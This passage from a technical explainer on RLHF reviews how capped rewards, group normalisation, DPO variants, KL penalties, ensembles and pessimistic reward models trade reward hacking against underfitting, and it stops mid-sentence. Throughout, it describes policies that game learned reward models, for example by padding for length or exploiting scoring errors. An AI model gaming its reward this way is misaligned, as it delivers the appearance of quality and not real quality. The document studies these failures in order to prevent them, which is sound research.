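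The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. One theorem bounds the variance of the critic's target by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount on later rewards, but the experiments used γ = 1, which makes this bound infinite. Another theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among methods whose average reward equals the sigmoid. This explains why a probability is better as a reward than a random 0 or 1 with the same average, but not why a sigmoid is better than other curves.

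### What the cap costs

The policy learns from differences between rewards. When two responses have similar scores, capping multiplies the difference between them by roughly the slope of the capping curve. For the sigmoid, that slope is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), where z is the response's score minus the reference response's score. For the log-sigmoid used by LSC, the slope is 1 − σ(z).

| Lead over the reference, z | Sigmoid reward | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
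|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At a lead of 4, the slope is about one-fourteenth of its value at 0, so the variance of closely spaced scores is about 200 times smaller. The cap is meant to flatten high scores in this way, because very high scores are the least trustworthy. But it flattens the scores of excellent responses as well as those of exploited errors, so the policy also gains little reward from improving an answer that is already very good.

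The slope is equally small at −4, where there is nothing to protect against. If all of the policy's responses to a prompt score about 4 points below the reference, PAR gives them almost the same reward, and the policy learns very little about which is least bad. This should be uncommon at the start of training, because the reference responses come from the same model. It becomes more likely when M = 1 and the single reference response is unusually good, or when a developer takes reference responses from a stronger model. The policy can still learn to avoid a terrible response if it also gives better ones to the same prompt, because a response at −4 earns 0.018 and one at 0 earns 0.5.

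Two results from Fu and colleagues support the general point that a flat curve slows learning, though they didn't measure this low-end cost directly. A sigmoid applied to the raw score, with no reference response to centre it, did significantly worse than PAR with one reference response. Raw scores can start anywhere on the curve, including on a flat part. They also tried a curve that rises slowly at first and then levels off abruptly. It had the disadvantages of both a weak and a strong reward, with lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

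The log-sigmoid stays steep for poor responses, so it avoids the problem at the low end. LSC's best checkpoint had a win rate of 72.2%, the highest of any method's best checkpoint, but its win rate fell to 47.6% by the end of the pass. This would fit LSC underfitting less and hacking more than PAR. However, its lead at the best checkpoint is small enough to be noise, and LSC also centres the curve at a high reference score, while PAR centres it at a typical one.

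The curve may also flatten too late. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's predicted preference agreed well with the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The curve's slope there is 0.16, still nearly two-thirds of its maximum, so the policy has a substantial incentive to move into the unreliable range.

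### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, changes the spread in another way. It needs no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives each one the value

A_i = (r_i − μ)/s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that group. Suppose that one group of five scores 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, and another scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Both groups get the values −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. A lead of 0.02 in the first group has as much influence as a lead of 2 in the second.

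Dividing by s can fix slow learning from close scores if the small differences are real, but no reward model is precise enough to make every small difference meaningful. Suppose the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.995 with quality. In a group where it has a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation is only 0.20. Dividing by s raises the second group's influence from about a tenth of the first group's to the same level, even though the order of the second group's scores is mostly due to chance.

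Random errors should largely cancel over many groups, though they waste training and cause some aimless drift, while consistent errors don't cancel. If five answers are equally good and the reward model slightly prefers longer ones, length determines the whole ranking, and the division turns a negligible bonus into a full-strength reward for padding. The division can reduce underfitting on some prompts and encourage reward hacking on others. This follows from the formula, but neither Razin and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested it separately.

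Dividing by the group's standard deviation also undoes most of a cap when the group's scores are close together. If five responses lead the reference by 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 points, the sigmoid squeezes their rewards into a range of 0.007. The division then stretches them to between −1.48 and 1.35, almost the same as without the sigmoid. As Fu and colleagues point out, any rescaling a·r + b with positive a cancels, so only the sigmoid's curvature can affect the result. This may be why PAR was only slightly better than plain GRPO in their experiments.

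Plain GRPO showed no reward hacking in those experiments. The win rate dipped late in training, but so did the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues think the absence of a critic made training more stable. GRPO may also have moved the policy less in the same amount of training. Their evidence for capping rewards comes from PPO, so it may not carry over to methods without a critic.

### Widening the spread or narrowing it

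The best evidence about a wide spread concerns underfitting. Razin and colleagues found that proxy and gold reward both rose faster early in training when the policy's responses had more varied scores. The effect on reward hacking is mostly inferred. Wrong differences in score affect the gradient as strongly as right ones, so a wider spread should bring on hacking sooner if the ranking is wrong. The results for RM-Gemma-2B are consistent with this, but that reward model was also inaccurate, so they don't show how much of the problem came from its spread.

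How a developer widens the spread matters too. Multiplying all scores by a constant also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the overall pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Training the reward model on the policy's own responses was more promising, because it doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses. Razin and colleagues also suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad responses, or combining several reward models, because it is less likely that every model will score a prompt's responses nearly equally.

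The measurements of what happens when the spread of scores is narrowed concern reward hacking. Fu and colleagues found that a centred sigmoid (PAR) delayed hacking under PPO and kept the policy good for longer. The claim that a cap also causes underfitting is largely inferred from the slope of the curve, though their results with badly placed curves support it. At its best checkpoint, PAR was within the noise of ordinary PPO, so any loss of quality was small in their setting. The loss could be larger on tasks where the policy has further to improve, because more of the useful differences in score would then lie on the flat part of the curve.

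A developer can check for a flat reward before training by drawing several responses per prompt from the initial policy and measuring the variance of their scores. The developer should also check how accurately the reward model ranks the same responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in gold reward after one pass, higher than either did alone.

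## Removing the reward model: direct preference optimisation

Developers who change the spread of the scores still have to train a reward model and manage a reinforcement learning run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which requires neither. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss, and the policy generates no responses during training. It became popular because it is simple and takes little compute. However, it doesn't eliminate reward hacking, and it lacks some of the protection that a separate reward model provides by accident.

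### How DPO works

DPO starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which π(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) divided by a normalising constant Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ·log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function. The first term on the right is called the implicit reward. If we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. What remains depends only on the policy:

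loss = −log σ(λh)

h = log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))

Here h starts at 0 and measures how far training has shifted the odds from the rejected response y_r towards the chosen response y_c. To match an 88% preference, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2, the policy has to multiply the odds of y_c over y_r by about 7 at λ = 1 and by about 485 million at λ = 0.1.

DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy if optimisation is exact and the policy can represent any distribution. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the loss has a minimum. In practice the two methods differ because data are limited, models can't represent every distribution and training stops early.

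DPO also makes diagnosis harder. The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is λ times the KL divergence, so it rises whenever the policy drifts, whether or not the responses improve. The optimization verification test needs a separate reward model, because in DPO the implicit reward minus the penalty is the same for every response by construction. A test based on the implicit reward could therefore never show that the policy was badly optimised for it.

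### How the KL penalty stops working

If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by exp(gap/λ), which is then also infinite for any λ, so the policy never gives the other response. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

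Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even though people's preferences rarely are. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and 80% of people prefer the better one, the correct reward gap is log 4, or about 1.39. The correct policy then gives the better response 80% of the time at λ = 1, but only 57% of the time at λ = 5.

If the dataset contains three labels for this pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour the better response, so that a true preference of 0.8 appears as 1.0. The DPO loss then has no minimum, because widening h always lowers it, and the policy moves towards giving the better response 100% of the time at either value of λ. The chance that all the labels favour the better response falls to 33% with five labels and 11% with ten. A single label is always unanimous, and there is a 20% chance that it favours the worse response, in which case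 the policy would learn never to give the better one.

Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with three responses and one label for each pair. One response beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to that response at every λ they tried.

### Why an underfitted reward model helps

Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model avoids this trouble in practice, despite using the same labels and the same loss, because it never reaches the infinite gap. Developers regularise it, so it underfits the labels. If it stopped at a gap of 3, the policy would give the better response 95% of the time at λ = 1 and 65% at λ = 5. Both figures are too high, but λ still controls the policy.

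Here the reward model underfits the labels in the dataset. A gap of 3 fits three unanimous labels worse than an infinite gap does, but it is closer to the true gap of 1.39. Underfitting protects only against exaggerated gaps. If the reward model ranks the wrong response first, a smaller gap slows reward hacking, but training still favours the wrong response.

I find the argument plausible, but Azar and colleagues didn't measure the effect in language models. Training also can't fit each pair separately, because the same parameters affect a language model's responses to many prompts, so conflicting labels on other pairs may keep the gap finite. Azar and colleagues also acknowledge that DPO training can be stopped early.

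### IPO and the cost of a bounded target

Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives h a finite target. Its loss for one pair is proportional to

(h − 1/(2λ))²

Once h reaches 1/(2λ), increasing it further raises the loss. A larger λ lowers this target, so the penalty still has an effect even when every label agrees. In the example above, mistaking a preference of 0.8 for 1.0 raises the better response's probability from 57% to 62% under IPO at λ = 1, and from 80% to 100% under DPO.

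The disadvantage is that IPO treats a strong preference almost the same as an overwhelming one. When the two responses start out equally likely and people prefer the better one with probability p, the best policy under IPO gives the better response with log odds of (p − 0.5)/λ. The table shows how often each method would give the better response if p were known exactly.

| True preference p | DPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 0.107 |
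|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 57% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 62% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 99% |

At λ = 1, IPO gives the worse response 38% of the time even when 99% of people reject it. That would be serious underfitting if the worse response were dangerous advice. Lowering λ to 0.107 fixes this case, but it also makes the policy respond much more strongly to the weak preference of 0.6, where a small sample of labels is most likely to be misleading. The columns show that IPO can't respond strongly enough to near-certain preferences and only slightly to weak ones at the same λ. They don't show that IPO is generally worse, because λ means different things in the two methods.

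### Overoptimisation within one pass over the data

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimisation would appear without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the gap reaches a fixed margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, setting different KL budgets with seven values of λ for each. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

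For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as the gold reward did in reinforcement learning. The decline also appeared within a single pass over the data. With the larger KL budgets, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after only 25% of the pass, then got worse as their KL divergence kept rising. Training for only one pass is a common safeguard for reward models, but one pass was often too long for these policies.

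Models trained with IPO moved less from the reference model at a given λ and seemed less prone to overoptimisation, as Azar and colleagues had predicted. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Under every method, the smallest model moved furthest and its performance began to decline almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The experiments therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall with increasing KL better than they support that particular formula. GPT-4 was the judge, so its own preferences affect the location of the peak.

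The training statistics were poor predictors of the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at ranking preference pairs had almost no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Within each model size, there was no visible relationship. The loss predicted the win rate no better than ranking accuracy did.

Limiting drift didn't stop the policies from relying on superficial features. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward better for weaker models and for policies with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve but didn't remove overoptimisation.

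### Where the probability goes

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. They could have 50% each, or 0.5% each with the remaining 99% on the third response, which nobody has judged.

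Rafailov and colleagues show that real datasets leave similar freedom, because they cover a tiny share of all possible responses. In a toy model of text generation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A separate reward model also has to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses, but DPO builds that extrapolation directly into the policy.

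A falling probability for the chosen responses isn't necessarily a fault, though. Developers usually train the reference policy on those responses first, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. In the summarisation runs, their probability fell both while the policy was improving and later, when it was getting worse.

### Bad responses that get lucky and good ones that don't

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace reward hacking to chance errors in parts of the data with few comparisons. They distinguish two types:

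- In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good because it happened to win a comparison, and training makes it more likely.
- In Type II reward hacking, a good response looks bad because it happened to lose, and training makes it less likely.

The worse response often wins a comparison. If its true reward is 1 point lower than the other's, it still has a 27% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three responses in which most of the data cover the best one and a poor one appears very rarely. For every positive λ, DPO and IPO have at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. More data about the best response don't help if the poor one has still won its only comparison.

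The Type II example starts with the best available policy. An unlucky label for a rare but good response then makes DPO reduce that response's probability. Training again has at least a 10% chance of making the policy more than 0.1 worse. The same is true of IPO when λ is at most 1.

Type II hacking makes a policy worse than the reference policy on the affected prompts, whereas an underfitted policy has improved too little. The two can look alike because in both cases the policy gives too few good responses, and an average over many prompts can hide the difference. If a policy improves on most prompts but loses good responses on a few, its small overall gain looks like weak optimisation. Training it harder on the same labels would make its responses to those few prompts even worse.

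A developer can compare the policy with the model it started from on each prompt. DPO can make even the chosen responses less likely, so it's better to check the odds of a good response relative to a worse one than the good response's probability alone. If those odds rose too little, the policy may have underfitted, and if they fell, the labels for that prompt need checking.

Both types of hacking can occur at very small KL divergences. Rashidinejad and Tian allow only policies in which no response is more than e times as likely as another. Such a policy can be at most about 0.12 nats from a uniform reference policy, yet the losses above are still possible. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy has underfitted. If a developer assumes it does and lowers λ to improve a disappointing policy, they may strengthen the wrong preference.

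Rashidinejad and Tian also point out that a divergence penalty can cause real underfitting by excluding good policies only because they are far from the starting policy, even when the data cover them well. Reducing λ may help on one prompt but worsen overoptimisation on another.

POWER-DL handles the two types of reward hacking separately. It adds a term that favours the responses people chose in the dataset, which prevents the failure in the Type I example. It also lets each label move towards the policy's current preference, fast enough that rare comparisons lose their influence before they have changed the policy much, while common comparisons keep theirs for longer. Without these changing labels, the method still fails in the Type II example.

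Rashidinejad and Tian compared the methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The dataset versions that used other models' responses had about 7,000 comparisons for HelpSteer2 and about 61,000 for UltraFeedback. In the other versions, the starting policy wrote the responses and a reward model chose the best and worst. χPO is described below.

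| Method | HelpSteer2, others' responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, others' responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

IPO did slightly better than DPO with the smaller dataset and much worse with the larger one. Underfitting from a bounded target could explain this, since caution helps less when there is more data. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and a poor choice of λ could produce the same result. POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every column, but it also handles length differently from DPO, so the results don't isolate the effect of its protection against chance errors.

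### A stronger penalty with a guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty penalises large increases in probability too weakly. KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref), whereas χ²-divergence depends on the average of π/π_ref. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.02, the average of π/π_ref is 50, while the KL divergence is only 3.9 nats.

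χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) uses both the KL and χ² penalties. It replaces log z in DPO's loss with z + log z, where z is π/π_ref, and clips the resulting reward gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the exact solution under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^10, or 22,000. Adding the χ² penalty reduces this limit to the order of 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the shortfall in mean true reward relative to any chosen comparison policy is at most a constant times

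V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward and V limits the differences in implicit reward. |Π| is the number of policies considered, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is the average of π/π_ref for the comparison policy. In the three-answer example, C is about 2 for a policy that always gives A and 50 for one that always gives C. χPO therefore needs far fewer comparisons to compete with the first policy than with the second. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy it could choose, even if the best policy is well covered.

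The guarantee has several conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with bounded rewards.
- The reference policy wrote the responses that people compared.
- The model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The differences in implicit reward stay within a known limit.
- λ suits the comparison policy's value of C, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues give a setting that avoids this problem, but its guarantee grows with C instead of √C.

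The second condition explains why χPO can still fail in Rashidinejad and Tian's examples, where the data need not come from the starting policy. It also fits their language-model results, in which χPO did much worse than DPO on other models' responses but about as well or slightly better on the policy's own. The guarantee concerns only the reward that generated the labels, so if annotators consistently prefer answers with invented links, χPO has no protection against learning to invent them. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the result describes how the error shrinks with more data but does not predict how small it will be in practice.

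In an example that Huang and colleagues constructed, the trade-off between reward hacking and underfitting is much worse for DPO than for χPO. Even with the best λ for each number of comparisons n, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would halve DPO's shortfall and cut χPO's to a tenth.

They also ran a small test on the Reddit summarisation task, with these win rates:

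| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With one pass at λ = 0.05, a common setting for DPO, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. χPO did better when training lasted longer or λ was smaller. Like capping rewards, it widened the range of safe settings but did not clearly improve the best result. χPO also fell to 48.0% after four passes at λ = 0.05, so it reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it.

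### When clean data still make the policy worse

Chance errors disappear with enough labels, but DPO can reduce quality even with unlimited, accurate data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) shows that this can happen when the policy can't represent the true reward. DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the policy can represent, measuring closeness with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

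The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the mean true reward is 1.

Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, with a reward gap of 1, and DPO can match this gap only by setting λθ to about 1. At λ = 5, θ becomes 0.2 and the mean reward falls to 0.94. If most comparisons are instead between the first two responses, θ becomes about −0.1 and the mean reward rises to about 1.03. The two-stage method with an accurate reward model raises the mean reward to about 1.04 regardless of which pairs people compare, because it evaluates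 the effect of θ on all three responses.

This failure is neither underfitting from weak optimisation nor a result of noisy labels. A model with a single parameter is an extreme case, but Gopalan and colleagues note that even a large language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. A large λ doesn't prevent the problem, because their proofs apply when λ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

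To correct it, Gopalan and colleagues developed AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, so that part no longer distorts the policy. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, compared with 27.1% after training with DPO and 25.4% for the starting model. The gain is large, but an exam score doesn't show whether AuxDPO delays overoptimisation.

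Whether a separate reward model helps depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then optimises a policy against it, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent the best policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it avoids the reward model's errors. If both models are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well.

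Shi and colleagues find that the reward model has an advantage over DPO when data is limited and only k of d features affect the true reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most of the order of √(k·log d / n), while DPO's is at least of the order of d/n. Ignoring constants, the first bound is smaller only while n is below d²/(k·log d), which is about a million comparisons when 10 of 10,000 features matter.

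## Stronger restraint: KL penalties, pessimistic rewards and limits on selection

Developers who keep a separate reward model can restrain optimisation by increasing the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, lowering the scores they trust least, or selecting from fewer responses. Each method can prevent reward hacking, but can cause underfitting if it also blocks good responses.

### Raising the KL penalty

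The simplest way to find out what a KL penalty prevents is to repeat a run with different penalty weights λ. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for a mathematics model in *ARMOR*. Their reward came from checking the final answer, not from a learned reward model, so their values of λ can't be used to choose λ for RLHF. But the sweep shows two ways a penalty can fail.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The training reward rose steadily, but validation accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition peaked and then fell. They made the best checkpoint the reference policy and resumed training from it with λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

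Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. Penalty weights (λ) up to 0.1 only delayed the fall, although 0.1 is a hundred times the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At λ = 1, accuracy held steady but stopped improving.

Huang and colleagues think accuracy fell because the model came to rely on solution patterns that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. The drop wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because training and validation answers had to meet the same standard.

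They attribute the weak protection to the direction in which the penalty measures KL divergence. It penalizes the policy for giving responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but penalizes it much less for dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. Suppose the reference policy uses ten methods equally often and the trained policy keeps only one. The divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, so the penalty is 0.23 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0023 at λ = 0.001. The penalty is the same whether the remaining method is the most reliable of the ten or a shortcut. In the other direction, which averages log π_ref − log π over the reference policy's responses, the divergence would be infinite.

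After 100 steps, raising λ had sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures but reduced the reverse divergence much less. This fits a policy that had dropped many of its earlier methods, though it doesn't prove that losing them lowered accuracy.

The model underfitted at λ = 1, in that the same reward could have produced further gains. The researchers' method, ARMOR, drops the penalty. It adds one correct response from the reference policy to each group of samples, and optimises a mixture of the trained and reference policies instead of the trained policy alone. Starting from the same checkpoint, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0% in 200 more steps. The gain on AIME 2025, from 15.2% to 18.1%, is the fairer measure because the researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 results. ARMOR would be harder to use with a learned reward model, since nothing would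 guarantee that the added responses were good.

### What the penalty leaves unrepaired

A policy trained on a learned reward model may be unusable without a KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In comparisons judged by a larger language model, its summaries beat human ones 40.2% of the time when trained with a KL penalty and 7.2% of the time when trained without one. The KL divergence was 9.2 nats with the penalty and 192.6 nats without it.

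Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that a KL penalty can help but call it a "last-resort hedge". For a suitable penalty weight λ, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to maximising the raw reward within a fixed KL budget. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy can follow a wrong score, but it doesn't correct the score.

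In the three-answer example, training multiplies the odds of the worst answer C over the best answer A by exp(0.02/λ). This factor is above 1 for every positive λ, so a larger penalty shrinks the shift towards C but cannot eliminate it. *Learning to summarize* and the gold-reward experiments are consistent with this, since a larger penalty there mostly reduced how far the policy moved.

A bound from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* expresses the same point. Take a policy's penalised objective under the reward model and subtract its penalised objective under the true reward. The two penalties cancel, and the size of the difference is at most

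√(1 + χ²) · √L

Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training data, and χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. A larger λ can reduce χ² by limiting how far the policy moves, but only a better reward model reduces L.

The argument is correct about the mechanism, but the penalty can still help. A reward model is often accurate near the reference policy, and a policy can improve a lot while staying there, as in the three-answer example.

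Wang and colleagues also point out that some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero improved reasoning using PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. DAPO's developers removed the term because they thought a model might need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Both projects show that training on checkable answers can work without a penalty, but they are weak evidence about learned reward models, which have more errors for a policy to exploit. DAPO is also the method whose accuracy fell in the ARMOR experiments.

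A policy's distance from the reference policy is an unreliable sign of hacking. Rashidinejad and Tian found that hacking could happen very close to the reference policy. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical comparison of optimisation methods, Wahi (2026) notes that a policy can also move far from the reference in directions where the score is accurate.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

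Developers can make rewards pessimistic by lowering scores they have reason to doubt, so that the policy gains less by exploiting a possible error. To find these scores, they can train several reward models on the same task and compare them. Averaging the models' scores cancels some chance errors. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a measure of disagreement from the average, also discourages responses on which the models differ. Uncertainty-penalised PPO trains the policy on scores reduced in this way.

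Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested ensembles in 2023 as a defence against overoptimisation. Eisenstein et al. concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The three-answer example shows why some hacking would remain. Suppose three reward models all give A a score of 0.62 but give C scores of 0.44, 0.64 and 0.84. The average still puts C first, at 0.64, while the lowest score puts it well below A. But suppose all three models learned the same excessive weight on the irrelevant feature and each gives C 0.64. C then ranks first whether we use the average or the lowest score, because the models don't disagree. Anthropic's split test would also miss an error that its reward models shared.

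Adding reward models won't remove an error that comes from the labels, such as the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for web links. Using different training data or architectures could make the models' errors less alike, but a developer would have to check this, because the models can agree on a wrong score.

Pessimism can also make a policy reject the best answer. A fourth answer, D, could have a true quality of 0.95 but be unlike anything in the comparison data, and the three models could give it 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Its lowest score is just below A's 0.62, so a policy trained on the lowest score would prefer A, although D is better and has the higher average score. The policy then underfits because the models disagree, which is also why it avoids C in the first case.

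### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

Xu and colleagues built pessimism into a single reward model with a method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning). They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. Draw 64 responses to each prompt from a fixed policy and select the one with the highest score.
2. Lower the scores of the selected responses relative to those of the reference policy's responses.
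3. Keep the reward model's predictions on the human comparisons as accurate as possible.

The second and third steps form one training loss, and the balance between them determines which high scores remain. If a response scores highly only because the reward model extrapolated badly, lowering its score should barely worsen the predictions. If the comparisons support the high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, which the loss penalizes. The method is therefore more selective than subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every unfamiliar response.

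PET improved best-of-N selection in the summarisation task at all four values of N tested. With N = 64, the win rate against human summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. With N = 128, the improvement was smaller, from 34.2% to 36.8%.

The PPO runs are more informative because Xu and colleagues tried the pessimistic reward model both with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy moved 114.0 nats from the reference policy and won 40.8% of comparisons. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model won only 7.2% without a penalty and 40.2% with one. PET therefore prevented a severe failure and could replace the penalty in this task, but it gave little or no further improvement.

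Combining the two safeguards lowered the win rate to 36.0%, at 11.6 nats. Xu and colleagues attribute this to excessive pessimism, which is plausible because the penalty excludes distant policies after PET has already lowered the suspicious scores. A better λ might have reduced the drop.

On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET without a penalty did better than PPO with a penalty (98.3% against 91.8%). A classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final evaluation, so the test measured the true objective exactly. This setup also ruled out any difference between human labels and human goals.

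That possibility limits what PET can do. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among those available to the method, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the comparison data cover the good policy. If the labels consistently favour a bad feature, the prediction loss keeps the scores of responses with that feature high. PET can correct overconfident extrapolation, but it can't correct the annotators' errors because it has no evidence independent of their labels.

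### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A developer could guard against errors in the reward model without estimating which responses are doubtful. The usual approach is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which considers a set of reward functions near the learned one and chooses the policy whose lowest mean reward across that set is highest. Wang and colleagues argue that this is too cautious and that the developer should instead limit regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would earn under the same reward function.

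The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a familiar answer is certainly worth 0.6, while an unfamiliar one could be worth anything from 0.4 to 1. DRO always chooses the familiar answer because it has the better worst case. But if the unfamiliar answer is really worth 1, that choice loses 0.4. Always choosing the unfamiliar answer loses at most 0.2. Minimising the worst-case regret means giving the unfamiliar answer two-thirds of the time, which limits the average loss to 0.13 whatever that answer is worth.

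Minimising regret therefore takes into account the reward lost by missing a good answer as well as by giving a bad one. But it also carries a greater risk of bad answers, because a policy that gives the unfamiliar answer two-thirds of the time will do worse than DRO if that answer is worth only 0.4.

For language models, Wang and colleagues assume that the errors in all the scores for one prompt add up to at most δ, ignoring their signs. In the worst case for DRO, the whole error falls on the response that the policy gives most often. DRO therefore maximises

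mean score − δ · (largest response probability)

The second term ignores which response scores highest and simply favours spreading probability out. The regret method, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), maximises

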